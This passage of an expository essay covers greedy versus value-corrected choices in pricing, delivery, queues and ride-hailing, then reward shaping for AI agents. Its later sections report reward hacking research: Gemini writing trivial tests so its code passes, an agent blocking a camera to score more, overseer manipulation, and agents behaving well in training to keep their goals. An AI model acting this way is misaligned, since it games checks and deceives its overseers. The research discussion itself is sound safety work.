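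The solution is to do all 20 quick jobs, all 10 standard ones and no long ones, which earns $3,000. The shop can enforce this with a constrained policy that sets quotas of 20, 10 and 0. It can also charge each job $50 for every hour it takes and accept only jobs that pay more than the charge. Any hourly charge between $25 and $60 gives the same choices, because long jobs pay $25 an hour and standard jobs pay $60.

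The two methods can give different results when the week's jobs differ from what the shop expected. If a customer offers $600 for a long job, the quotas still rule it out. With time priced at $50 an hour, the job scores $200, so the shop accepts it. If it replaces four standard jobs, the shop earns $3,120 that week. The hourly price also does better if only 10 quick jobs but 15 standard ones come in, because the quotas leave 10 hours unused that the shop could have filled with five more standard jobs, worth $600 in total.

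But suppose 20 customers bring standard jobs early in the week. At $50 an hour, the shop accepts all of them, has no time left for quick jobs and earns $2,400. With the quotas, it would have stopped at 10 standard jobs and still earned $3,000. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer, 1997) describes the same contrast in climate policy, where a tax fixes the marginal cost of compliance but leaves the amount of emissions uncertain, and a quota does the opposite.

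A manager can reduce both kinds of error by solving the program again during the week with the remaining hours and expected requests. Sun, Wang and Zhou explain in *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithms for Quantity-Based Network Revenue Management* (2020) that a seller who accepted too many customers of one type can then make up for it by accepting fewer of them later. Some methods that frequently re-solve the program keep the total loss below a constant, no matter how large the market is.

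The benefit of re-solving depends on how the seller uses the new solution. In *Analysis of Deterministic LP-Based Booking Limit and Bid Price Controls*, Jasin and Kumar (2013) prove that re-solving doesn't improve the order of the loss if the seller turns each solution into quotas or prices. One weakness of prices is that they treat identical requests alike. With 36 hours instead of 40, the repair shop should do 8 of the 10 standard jobs, but any fixed price makes it accept either all of them or none. Some methods with a bounded loss use the solution as a probability of acceptance.

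### Seats that are valuable only together

Adding up separate prices can also fail when resources depend on each other. In an example by Talluri and van Ryzin, two connecting flights have one free seat each, and two periods remain. In the first period, a through passenger who needs both seats and pays $500 appears with probability 0.4. Otherwise a local passenger appears, who pays $250 for one seat and is equally likely to want either flight. In the second period, only a through passenger can appear, with probability 0.8.

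Keeping both seats for the second period is worth 0.8 × 500 = $400. The airline should therefore refuse a local passenger in the first period and accept a through passenger, a policy that earns $440 on average. No pair of prices produces these choices, because each price would have to be above $250 to keep out local passengers, and their sum could not exceed $500 without also keeping out through passengers. If it uses prices, the airline does best by turning everyone away in the first period, which earns $400 on average.

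The corrected score still works. Giving up one seat costs $400, the same as giving up both, because a through passenger needs both. Adding separate prices for the two seats would count that $400 twice.

This problem matters less in large networks, where one seat is a small part of the total and losing it hardly changes the value of the others. Talluri and van Ryzin prove that if capacity and demand grow in proportion, a well-chosen set of fixed prices loses a share of revenue that shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the network's size.

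### Holding long deliveries back

Sometimes a planner can work out a good estimate of future value from the kind of reward involved, without a forecast. *Potential-Based Greedy Matching for Dynamic Delivery Pooling* (Ma, Ma and Romero, 2025) studies platforms that let one courier deliver two orders in a single trip. Each order can wait for a limited time, and when that time is up, the platform either pools it with another order or sends it alone.

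In their basic model, all orders start from the same place and go to points along one road. A courier who delivers two orders together travels only to the farther point, so pooling saves the length of the shorter trip. The best possible partner for an order is one with the same destination, which saves the whole length of one trip. Ma and colleagues credit half of that saving to each order and call it the order's potential. Their rule picks the partner with the highest value of

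distance saved − half the partner's trip length

Suppose a 2 km order has to leave now, while a 1.8 km order and two 8 km orders are waiting. A greedy policy pools the 2 km order with an 8 km one, because that saves 2 km instead of 1.8. It then pools the 1.8 km order with the other 8 km one, for a total saving of 3.8 km. With the correction, an 8 km partner scores 2 − 4 = −2 and the 1.8 km partner scores 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9. The two short orders therefore leave together, the two long ones can leave together later, and the total saving is 9.8 km.

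Half the trip length is close to the true shadow price in a busy market. When all the orders are known, the best plan is to sort them by length and pair neighbors. If one order disappears, the pairs of shorter orders shift, and the loss is the sum of every second gap between the shorter lengths. When there are many orders with randomly distributed lengths, those gaps add up to about half the length of the missing order.

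The guarantee holds for any sequence of orders, even one chosen to cause trouble. If the longest possible trip has length 1, a greedy policy can lose a quarter of that length per order compared with a planner who knows the future, no matter how many orders are available to choose from. The corrected rule loses at most about

(1 + log₂(d + 2)) / (2(d + 1))

per order over a long run, where d is the number of new orders that arrive while one waits. That is about 10% of the longest trip at d = 30 and 3% at d = 130.

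Ma and colleagues then ran simulations with eight days of lunchtime orders from one city served by Meituan, a Chinese delivery platform. About 130 orders came in per minute. If each could wait up to one minute, the corrected rule achieved about 80% of the savings possible with perfect foresight and cut the total distance by over 20%. With a five-minute limit, it cut the distance by about 30%, against a theoretical maximum of 50%. Under that limit, orders waited 3.7 minutes on average, and long ones tended to wait longer than short ones.

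They also tried shadow prices estimated from the other seven days of data, which did worse. Few orders shared the same origin and destination, so each estimate relied on very little data or averaged over a large area. Prices calculated in hindsight from the same day's orders did better than the simple rule, but no platform could know those orders in time.

Whether the rule helps depends on the reward. If the reward for pooling grew with the distance between two destinations, both the greedy policy and the corrected rule could lose a constant amount per order. If the reward depended only on how close the destinations were, every order would have the same potential and the correction would change nothing, though greedy matching already does well in that case. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a more elaborate method might beat theirs.

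### Queue lengths as prices

In a queueing system, each step can use the current queue lengths to account for the future. For example, three radio links stand in a row and neighbors interfere, so in each time slot either the two outer links send a packet each or the middle link sends one. A packet arrives at each outer link in half of the slots, independently, and at the middle link in 40% of them. The system can handle this load because the outer links can share the same half of the slots, which leaves enough for the middle link.

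Now suppose an outer packet earns 2 and a middle packet earns 1. A greedy policy uses the outer links whenever either has a packet. Both outer queues are empty in only a quarter of the slots, so the middle queue grows by about 15 packets every 100 slots.

The MaxWeight rule instead chooses the feasible combination of services that maximizes

Σ Qⱼσⱼ

where Qⱼ is the length of queue j and σⱼ is the number of jobs it would serve there. The middle link therefore sends a packet once its queue is longer than the two outer queues combined. If aⱼ jobs arrive at queue j and σⱼ leave, the square of its length changes by roughly 2Qⱼ(aⱼ − σⱼ). The rule has no influence on arrivals, so at each step it reduces the sum of the squared queue lengths about as much as possible. It is greedy with respect to a value function that counts one long queue as worse than several short ones.

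When every job leaves after a single service, MaxWeight keeps the queues stable at any arrival rates that some policy could handle. *Stability of MaxWeight-(α,g)* (2013) calls it striking that a myopic rule can do this. The planner doesn't need to know the arrival rates, because a neglected queue grows until MaxWeight serves it.

The guarantee fails when jobs pass through several stations. Bramson, D'Auria and Walton (2019) prove this in *Stability and Instability of the MaxWeight Policy*, using two stations arranged much like the Rybko–Stolyar network. In each step, a station serves either one last-stage job or up to six new ones, and new jobs spread over many separate queues. With 30 such queues per station and a load of only 68%, the number of jobs grows without limit.

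The value assigned to a new job is too low in this network. If 600 last-stage jobs are waiting in one queue, the station turns to new jobs only when one of the 30 new-job queues reaches 100 jobs. By then about 3,000 new jobs may be waiting, and the other station has run out of last-stage work.

BackPressure, a related rule, also considers where each job goes next. It subtracts the length of the next queue from the length of the current one and multiplies the difference by the service rate, so moving a job into a crowded queue scores low. In the Rybko–Stolyar example, East can finish 1.67 last-stage jobs per minute or pass on 10 new westbound ones. If 60 last-stage jobs are waiting at East and no westbound jobs are waiting at West, finishing jobs scores 60 × 1.67 = 100. East then switches to the new westbound jobs as soon as more than 10 are waiting, which gives West work. If West already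 had 8 westbound jobs waiting, East would switch only when more than 18 new ones were waiting.

Bramson and colleagues note that BackPressure is stable in multi-step networks whenever any policy is, but using it requires knowing how likely jobs are to go from one queue to another. Maximum-pressure rules extend the idea to systems where one activity can use several servers or draw on several queues. In *Maximum Pressure Policies in Stochastic Processing Networks*, Dai and Lin (2005) consider systems such as chip factories, networks of data switches and large call centers.

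A stable policy can still leave jobs waiting a long time, because a queue has to build up before it affects the choice. *From Local to Global Stability in Stochastic Processing Networks* points out that MaxWeight and BackPressure also require central coordination and are hard to compute for a large network.

Planners can also combine fixed prices with current queue lengths. In *Dynamic control of stochastic matching systems in heavy traffic*, Ata and Xu (2025) solve a linear program based on average arrival rates, then adjust the resulting plan to the current queues using a value function learned by a neural network. Their policy beat the existing policies they compared it with on nine test problems, the largest of which had 120 types of participant.

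### Learned driver values at Lyft

A ride-hailing trip removes an available driver from one place and adds one in another. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft added both effects to its matching scores. The system estimates V(s), the amount an available driver at a given place and time will earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the estimate is the average, $225.

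The score of a trip, called its advantage, is

Δ(s, a) = r + (1 − p)(γ^d V(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the expected fare, p the probability of a cancellation, d the length of the trip and γ the discount factor. V(s) is the future value given up by using the driver here, and V(s′) is the future value of having a driver at the destination afterward. Designers of AI training use a similar correction, called reward shaping.

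Suppose a driver downtown, where V is $200, could take a $20 trip to a suburb where V will be $150, or a $12 trip to an airport where V will be $210. With a 10% chance of cancellation and no discounting, the suburban trip scores 20 + 0.9 × (150 − 200) = −25, and the airport trip scores 12 + 0.9 × (210 − 200) = 21. A greedy policy based only on fares would choose the suburb.

Every few seconds, Lyft solves an assignment problem that gives each driver at most one rider and maximizes the total score. It then uses the results to update the values. If the driver completes the airport trip, the fare plus the value at the airport comes to $222, $22 more than the estimate of $200 for downtown. The system then raises the downtown estimate by a small fraction of that $22.

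In 2021 Lyft tested the new method with a switchback experiment, turning it on and off for a whole region at a time. Using the new scores for only half of the riders wouldn't have given a fair comparison, because both halves would share the same drivers. If the new scores spread drivers more evenly across the city, riders in the comparison group would benefit too.

Azagirre and colleagues describe a simplified version of the design, in which hours are grouped in pairs and the new method runs in one randomly chosen hour of each pair. The assignments switch the following week, so each hour of the week runs once with the new method and once without it. Lyft also discarded the data from just before and just after each switch between methods.

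One-hour blocks were too short. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch to the new method, so measuring its full effect required blocks of more than four hours, which was unusually long for Lyft. The delay arose because the method can move drivers only by giving them trips that riders have already requested. Even if it correctly values a driver in downtown New York, it can't send one there until a rider wants to go that way. With one-hour blocks, some of the new method's benefit would also have been counted in the old method's results, because the old method would have started its next hour with drivers the new one had placed well.

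The new method reduced the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver by 13% and the share that riders canceled by 3%. The share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. The experiment measured these changes directly, whereas Lyft used internal models to estimate the additional revenue at more than $30 million a year. In 2021, Lyft introduced the method everywhere it operated.

Two other companies report gains from similar methods. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) found that drivers' total income rose by over 1.3% in tests at the Chinese company DiDi. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* reports 0.52% higher driver earnings and 2.2% fewer rider cancellations in switchback experiments. It also reports that the method runs in over 400 cities. These percentages are modest, but each company compared the new method with a matching system already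 in commercial use.

### Wrong and outdated values

A corrected score can lead to bad choices if its prices are wrong, though small errors often do no harm. The repair shop makes the right choices at any price from $25 to $60 an hour. At $65 it refuses standard jobs and earns $1,800 instead of $3,000. At $20 it accepts long jobs, and if those come first, it earns only $1,000, as it would under the greedy policy.

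Using averages can make the price too low. If an airline expects 95 customers for 100 seats, the standard linear program sets the price of a seat at zero, although demand may well exceed 100. Talluri and van Ryzin report that these prices still did well in simulations when the airline recalculated them often.

A price can also lead to the right decisions for the usual customers without matching what a seat is worth. If the customers who pay the most always book first, the airline should accept everyone in order, and a price of zero does that. But if a large group asks early for cheap seats, a price of zero would let the group take seats that later customers would have bought for more.

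For drivers, only differences in value matter much. If every estimate in a city is $30 too high, the error nearly cancels out because V is added once and subtracted once, but an error about a single place doesn't cancel. Suppose canceled flights cut the true value at the airport from $210 to $140. The $12 trip there now has a true advantage of 12 + 0.9 × (140 − 200) = −42, worse than the −25 for the suburb. A system still using the old value would keep sending drivers to the airport, adding to the surplus there.

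How long such a mistake lasts depends on how often the system updates its values. Uber retrains its model weekly and compares the predictions with what drivers earned. When the predictions become less accurate, the matching system automatically relies on them less. Lyft updates its values continuously. Its values in Miami rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and returned to it a few days later.

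Faster updates don't help if the model leaves out something important. An early version of Lyft's method missed some complexities of the marketplace and recommended inferior matches in a significant number of cases. Feedback is also slow, because the full effect of a match often appears only hours later, after the driver has completed several more trips. By then, many other decisions have affected the driver's earnings, so it is hard to tell how much the original match contributed.

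## Per-step rewards in the training of AI agents

Developers who train AI agents find it hard to tell how much a single action contributed to the final result, just as Lyft found it hard to tell how much a single match contributed to what a driver earned hours later. An agent that repairs a program may spend an hour on many actions, such as reading files, editing code and running tests, before anyone can see whether the program works. The developer can reward only the final result (an outcome reward) or can also score the steps along the way (process rewards).

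Both kinds of reward often come from a second model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish outcome reward models, which score a complete answer, from process reward models, which score each step in light of the steps before it. A step's score can reflect whether the step is correct in itself or whether it makes a correct final answer more likely. These can differ, because a line of algebra can be correct without helping to solve the problem. Only a score based on the likelihood of a correct final answer takes future steps into account, as a value function does.

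How training uses the process rewards matters just as much. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds them up over a long horizon, so an action gets credit for what follows from it, while myopic optimization credits an action only with its immediate reward. Suppose one action earns 0 but makes a later reward of 10 possible, and another earns 1 but leads to no later reward. With the same process rewards, ordinary training favors the first action and myopic optimization favors the second.

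People have used the term "process supervision" for both methods. Lindner, a Google DeepMind researcher, recalls in Filan's interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* that some people once used it for the myopic version. He says it now usually means rewarding individual steps while still optimizing their sum.

### Shaping rewards without changing the goal

Suppose an agent has to find the cause of a bug, write a fix and submit it. A correct submission earns 10 points. To speed up learning, the developer adds 3 points whenever the agent finds the cause or writes a fix. The agent can now write a fix, delete it and write it again for another 3 points, so it has no reason to submit until its time runs out.

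Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer gives every state a potential Φ, an estimate of how promising that state is, and adds the following amount to the reward for each step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the step, s′ the state after it and γ the discount factor. The potential is zero once the task is over. Suppose it is 2 at the start, 5 once the agent knows the cause and 8 once it has written a fix. Without discounting, the rewards are as follows:

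| Step | Outcome reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | 0 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 3 |
| Write a fix | 0 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 3 |
| Submit it | 10 | 0 − 8 = −8 | 2 |

The total is 8, which is the outcome reward minus the starting potential of 2. The other potentials cancel because the agent gains each one on reaching a state and loses it on leaving. The agent now loses 3 points by deleting the fix, the same number it gains by rewriting it. An agent that submits a guess right away, with a 30% chance of being correct, gets 3 − 2 = 1 on average. Shaping subtracts the same 2 points from every policy's total, so careful work beats guessing by 7 points with or without it, and the best policy stays the same.

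Even a poor potential leaves the best policy unchanged. If the designer overlooks the value of knowing the cause and sets that potential at 2, the three steps earn 0, 6 and 2, still 8 in total. Myopic optimization lacks this protection. Finding the cause earns 0 at that step and guessing earns 1, so the agent learns to guess.

Myopic optimization works well only when the potentials are close to the true values. In this example, every state before submission is worth 10 to an agent that works carefully. With those potentials, finding the cause scores 0 and guessing scores 3 − 10 = −7, so the best action in the current step is also the best in the long run. Lyft's matching score has the same form.

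### When process rewards preserve the best outcome

Many process rewards score each step separately, with no guarantee that the scores cancel out. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (2026), Wu, Wang and Yao give a condition under which optimizing such rewards still gives the best outcome. Every behavior that maximizes the process rewards also maximizes the outcome if and only if, at each point in a task, every action that allows the highest total process reward from there on also allows the best expected outcome. A tie for the highest process reward can violate this condition if one of the tied actions is worse for the outcome.

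The condition is close to a definition, but developers can use it to decide what to check. The totals must rank the actions correctly, even if the score for a single step looks odd. Suppose an agent must say which of two parts in a machine has failed. A correct answer is worth 1, and the agent can run two tests, each of which subtracts 0.1 from its reward. Neither test is informative alone, but together they identify the failed part. Running both tests earns 0.8, while guessing earns 0.5 on average.

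Suppose the process reward for a test is the increase in the chance of a correct answer, minus the penalty for running it. The first test earns −0.1 and the second earns 0.4. If training counts only the current step's reward, the agent never runs the first test. If training also adds a fraction γ of the second test's reward to the first's, the first test scores −0.1 + 0.4γ, so the agent runs it when γ exceeds 0.25.

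Wu and colleagues trained small neural networks on a richer version of this problem, in which each tool call carries a penalty and returns uncertain evidence, and dynamic programming can find the best policy. Networks trained on outcomes behaved most like that policy, while those trained on a one-step process reward behaved most like a rule that looks only one tool call ahead. Networks trained on a potential-based process reward stayed close to the best policy.

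When the researchers varied γ, behavior shifted from the short-sighted rule to the best policy between 0.5 and 0.7. The condition held in every situation they checked only once γ reached a value between 0.9 and 0.95, and raising it further changed little. At γ = 1, the process rewards added up to the true outcome apart from a constant, so short-sightedness alone caused the worse behavior at low γ, as in the queues. Qwen2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, showed the same contrast between outcome and one-step rewards when given the task in ordinary language.

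### A model that wrote its own tests

Faulty process rewards raise a different problem. Liu and colleagues report that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models for choosing among a model's answers. That advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can do better. One reason is that process scores tend to be noisier, which can lead to severe reward hacking, where the model scores high without doing what the designer wanted.

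Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied this with a coding task in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper. Their agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. It first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program was the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

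The researchers used 649 of their 1,149 problems for training. They told the agent to act like a bad programmer because it was already so good at such problems that training would otherwise have had little to improve.

After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent was exploiting the rewards heavily. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed all ten. This earned slightly more reward than sorting the list, because the program was eight characters shorter and the length penalty was 0.002 points per character. Later in training, the agent usually wrote programs that returned a fixed value. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests.

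Neither step would have been enough alone, because easy tests are harmless if the program is good, and a program that returns its input unchanged fails proper tests. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, in which getting the high reward requires at least two steps.

The process reward for the tests didn't prevent it, because ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the program's reward. The test reward counted only a tenth as much as the program's reward, so a score of zero on the tests would have lowered the agent's reward by 0.1, while passing them all could raise it by up to 1.

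### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues' remedy is MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). It credits each action only with the reward for its own step, but that reward includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later.

Ordinary training: maximize r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA: maximize rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a team or another model. Like the corrected scores for airline seats and drivers, the sum combines an immediate reward with a future value. Lyft learned its future values from what drivers went on to earn, but an overseer under MONA has to judge an action without seeing what it leads to.

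If the approval equals the true future value under the best policy, the Bellman equation implies that MONA finds the best policy. If the approval equals the future value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterward. At the next step it can improve on the expert again.

In the coding task, both methods used the same rewards, and the test score served as the approval. The only difference was that under MONA, the program's reward no longer counted toward the test-writing step. With this change, the agent wrote more varied tests, and its program for the sorting problem sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the reward that the agents could influence but did better on the separate tests.

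This success depended partly on how the overseer, a scoring model, rated thorough tests. Lindner told Filan that it probably gave them slightly higher scores, although its instructions covered only correctness. If it had scored correctness alone, easy and thorough tests would have received equal scores, and the result would have depended on which kind the agent tended to write at the start. Lindner considers a slight preference for sensible work realistic, since a human overseer would also find ten identical tests strange.

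MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. The agent sometimes still wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test, though the penalty for long programs discouraged this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step cheating is usually easier to detect, so a developer should make the steps short enough to evaluate accurately.

### Why approval must not depend on the results

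An overseer who waited to see the results could judge each action more accurately. But if the agent later cheated successfully, the high score would also make the actions that prepared for the cheating look good. In the coding task, an overseer who rated tests by how well the program did on them would approve easy tests, just as ordinary training did.

Farquhar and colleagues rank approval as safest when overseers ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. This limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. But the researchers expect that overseers should often instead judge how useful an action is if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next.

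A prediction market could forecast results more accurately, but it might predict a high reward without revealing that the reward would come from cheating. Simulating the rest of the task creates a similar problem. In the last method in the ranking, the overseer plays out the whole task in the real environment and bases approval on the final reward, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. In an experiment with loan decisions, ordinary training taught the model to break a rule about which facts it could use. Training with MONA did not, but the violations returned when approval depended on how the decisions turned out.

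### The incentive theorem

Farquhar and colleagues explain what MONA changes with a causal influence diagram, whose arrows show which variables affect which others. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if a path of arrows runs from its action through that variable to a reward that counts for the action. In ordinary training, an action affects the current state, each state affects the next, and every state affects a reward that counts, so the agent has a control incentive over all later states and rewards.

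MONA rewards each action only with its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. By the theorem, the agent has a control incentive over the current state and these two rewards, but not over any later state or reward. In the coding task, training therefore gives the agent no incentive to write tests that will make the program easy to write, though it does give the agent an incentive to make the tests look good to the overseer.

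The theorem describes what training rewards and doesn't guarantee how the trained agent will behave. An agent may also take a step that prepares for a hack because that step happens to look good immediately. Nor does a longer horizon ensure a higher total reward. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. Looking one step ahead, an agent picks the first path, which totals 91. Looking two steps ahead, it compares −9 with 9 and picks the second, which totals −91. Looking three steps ahead, it picks the first again. Because of such cases, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that shortening the horizon always rules out a given kind of hack.

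### The camera experiment

Farquhar and colleagues studied longer plans in a simulated 4×4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so the camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The second box earns 1 point, while the extra moves lose less than 0.5 because the task lasts at most 50 moves, so an agent with a long horizon gets more reward from this hack whenever it is possible.

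The approval came from a policy that solved the task as intended. That policy would push in only one box whether or not the camera was blocked, so its approval gave the agent no reason to block the camera. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box, as intended. With longer horizons, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack needed fewer moves.

When the researchers then added random errors to the approval, a very short horizon often left the agent unable to finish the task, while a long one still led to hacking. Horizons in between, roughly 5 to 15 steps by Lindner's recollection, still produced the intended behavior. The experiment didn't test an overseer who consistently overrated the preparation for a hack, which would be more dangerous than random errors.

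*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines where the approval would come from in practice, when nobody has a policy that already solves the task. Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behavior and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The first two rows of the table come from the original researchers' published data on neural networks, which Heath checked without repeating the full training. The third row is Heath's best result with learned approval.

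| Training | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, approval from a policy that solves the task | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to hack it. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back. The result does show that the original experiment's success depended heavily on nearly perfect approval.

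### When short sight protects

In the markets and queues, the reward measured what the planner wanted, so ignoring the future could only reduce performance. MONA relies on the opposite case, where the reward does not match the intended goal. For example, the clerk kept a commission even on units that buyers returned, and when the clerk looked a day ahead, the owner's revenue fell from 5 to 3.

More generally, suppose a harmful plan reduces reward by c now and brings an undeserved reward g at the next step. Ordinary training reinforces the plan if γg is greater than c. Myopic optimization never reinforces it if c is above zero. The same conditions apply to a useful action that reduces reward now and brings a benefit later, such as the first of the two tests on the broken machine. Myopic optimization alone would therefore not reinforce that action either, and the approval is meant to correct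 this.

This works if the overseer can see why the useful steps are useful and sees no point in the harmful ones. An overseer who wants one box in a hole would see no point in blocking a camera. The clerk's plan is harder to stop, because an owner who didn't know about the refunds would expect 6 from holding the unit and would approve.

In the interview, Filan describes this as a problem of partial knowledge. The danger arises when overseers foresee a plan's high reward but not its harm. If they don't foresee the reward, they give the plan no extra approval, and if they foresee both the reward and how it comes about, they reject the plan. Lindner considers partial knowledge less likely than either of the other cases, but agrees that a prediction market could produce it.

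### Lost capability

MONA rules out beneficial plans that the overseer doesn't understand along with the harmful ones. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players at first thought it was a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would have made this move difficult or impossible to learn.

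Filan is less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. People can often recognize a good idea that they wouldn't have had themselves. Lindner gives the example of supervising research, where judging a student's proposal is much easier than coming up with it, and concludes that MONA could produce agents well above human level. The overseer can also be a team that spends days on one judgment, since training can take place offline. Filan proposes testing this directly by training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's evaluations and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur.

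The disadvantage of per-step rewards also depends on the length of a step. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent could not cause catastrophic harm or set up something irreversible. A developer might stop an agent after an hour and ask whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and grading the result. Lindner notes that chatbot training from human feedback is already close to MONA, because it typically optimizes one response at a time.

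In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, and instead to monitor them and correct the reward whenever someone noticed a hack. They proposed MONA for agents that can hack rewards in ways nobody notices, because monitoring and correction fail with such agents.

### Gaming the approval

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a deeper objection in 2020, before MONA existed. Any approval function M, Ngo pointed out, gives the same best actions as ordinary training with the reward

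R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

This is the Bellman equation solved for the reward, with M replacing the value of each action. If approval accurately reflects long-term value, an agent that maximizes it benefits from long-term planning as much as any other agent. Ngo concluded that short-sighted training offers no inherent safety and makes the supervisor's job much harder, because the supervisor has to predict results instead of observing them.

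Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, accepted the equivalence for perfect feedback but argued that errors in reward and errors in approval have different effects. A small error in an ordinary reward can make a disastrous plan optimal, because training searches for whatever earns the most reward. A small error in approval is less likely to do so, because the supervisor would have to approve the steps of that plan. Shah's example was a simulated racing boat that collected points by going around in circles, which a person judging each action would not have approved.

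Ngo replied that for approval to be useful, the supervisor must base it on predicted results. A supervisor who approves whatever leads to more berries will also approve of gaining the power to collect them. If the supervisor can spot and disapprove of dangerous ways of gaining power, an ordinary reward could penalize them too.

Ngo also described an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book, and may approve because the imagined propaganda is persuasive. Ngo argued that if the supervisor's prediction is too vague to include the propaganda, it is probably also too vague to train a good novelist.

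Lindner replied in 2025 that such a policy could be optimal under MONA, but that training would be unlikely to find it, because training improves an agent through small changes, each of which has to earn more approval at the time. Ngo's example starts with an agent that already plans to manipulate the overseer. Filan answered with an agent that makes chemicals and happens to produce one that leaves the overseer slightly woozy and content. If the overseer approves now because they foresee being in a good mood later, each slightly stronger dose earns more approval. Lindner's only answer to this case was that the later result had leaked into the approval.

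Ngo and Shah both thought that someone has to predict the results of plans that take decades, because no developer can wait that long to give a reward. They disagreed about whether supervisors can judge actions without estimating their consequences. Shah also expected methods such as debate between AI systems to make the overseer more capable than the agent, which would make the overseer harder to fool.

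They also discussed letting the supervisor watch a whole task before approving each step. Ngo warned that this would again reward multi-step manipulation, and MONA prohibits basing approval on observed results for the same reason.

### Goals that training did not reward

Ngo and Shah also agreed that short-sighted training does not necessarily make an agent short-sighted. A language model has already learned a lot before reinforcement learning begins, and developers may have given it a character with aims of its own. MONA removes the reward for multi-step hacks, but an agent could still carry them out for other reasons.

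*Open Problems with Myopia* describes agents that care only about the current step but still act as if they cared about later ones. In its example, pressing a button gives the agent 1 point now and takes away 10 points in the next round. A short-sighted agent should press it, unless it assumes that its earlier self reasoned exactly as it does. In that case, if it presses, it expects that its earlier self pressed too, leaving it with 1 − 10 = −9 points this round. It expects 0 if it doesn't press, so it leaves the button alone.

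Uncertainty can have the same effect. Suppose instead that pressing loses the agent 10 points in every round after the thousandth, and the agent doesn't know which round it is in. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past the thousandth round, the expected loss exceeds the 1 point it would gain. An AI agent that couldn't tell training from real use might likewise behave well in training to avoid changes to its goals.

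These examples assume an agent that reasons about its own copies and its place in time, and they don't show that training would produce one. Farquhar and colleagues accept the general point and recommend combining MONA with other methods. They also tested whether MONA could remove an existing habit, starting with a camera agent that always hacked the reward. In the best of three runs, this agent learned to push in a single box about as quickly as an untrained agent had with MONA. But it was hacking openly when the MONA training began, so the training could correct it, which would not have been possible with an agent that held back until after training.

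## How far language-model agents choose greedily

Training rewards do not determine how a finished agent behaves, so researchers must test agents for greed directly. The result depends partly on what the language model is asked to do. It can read the current state and choose each action itself, or it can write a policy as a program that chooses the actions. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, calls the first use level 0. At level 1, the model writes a policy for one system whose parameters it knows. At level 2, it writes an algorithm that produces a policy for any system of a given kind.

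In the example with a fast and a slow server, a level-0 agent would repeatedly decide whether to send a waiting job to the slow one. A level-1 model could simulate several thresholds, find that four waiting jobs works best, and write that threshold into the program. A level-2 model would write code that finds the threshold for any pair of speeds and any arrival rate. Greedy choices are mainly a danger at level 0, because a model that writes a policy can compare long-run averages before the first job arrives.

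### Settling too early

The simplest test of level-0 choices is the bandit problem. An agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons, which pay random amounts with unknown averages. Each press changes only what the agent knows about the buttons, so a greedy agent misses out on information.

Suppose an agent knows that one button gives a reward of 0.5 per press. A second button either gives 0.9 on every press, with probability one third, or always gives nothing. One press would show which. A greedy agent never tries the second button, because it expects only 0.3 from it, and collects 25 over 50 presses. Trying the second button once and then keeping the better one yields 31.3 on average. Trying it raises the expected total whenever at least three presses remain.

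A standard rule called the upper confidence bound adds the value of information to each button's score, much as a shadow price corrects the score of an airline seat. For payoffs between 0 and 1, one version is

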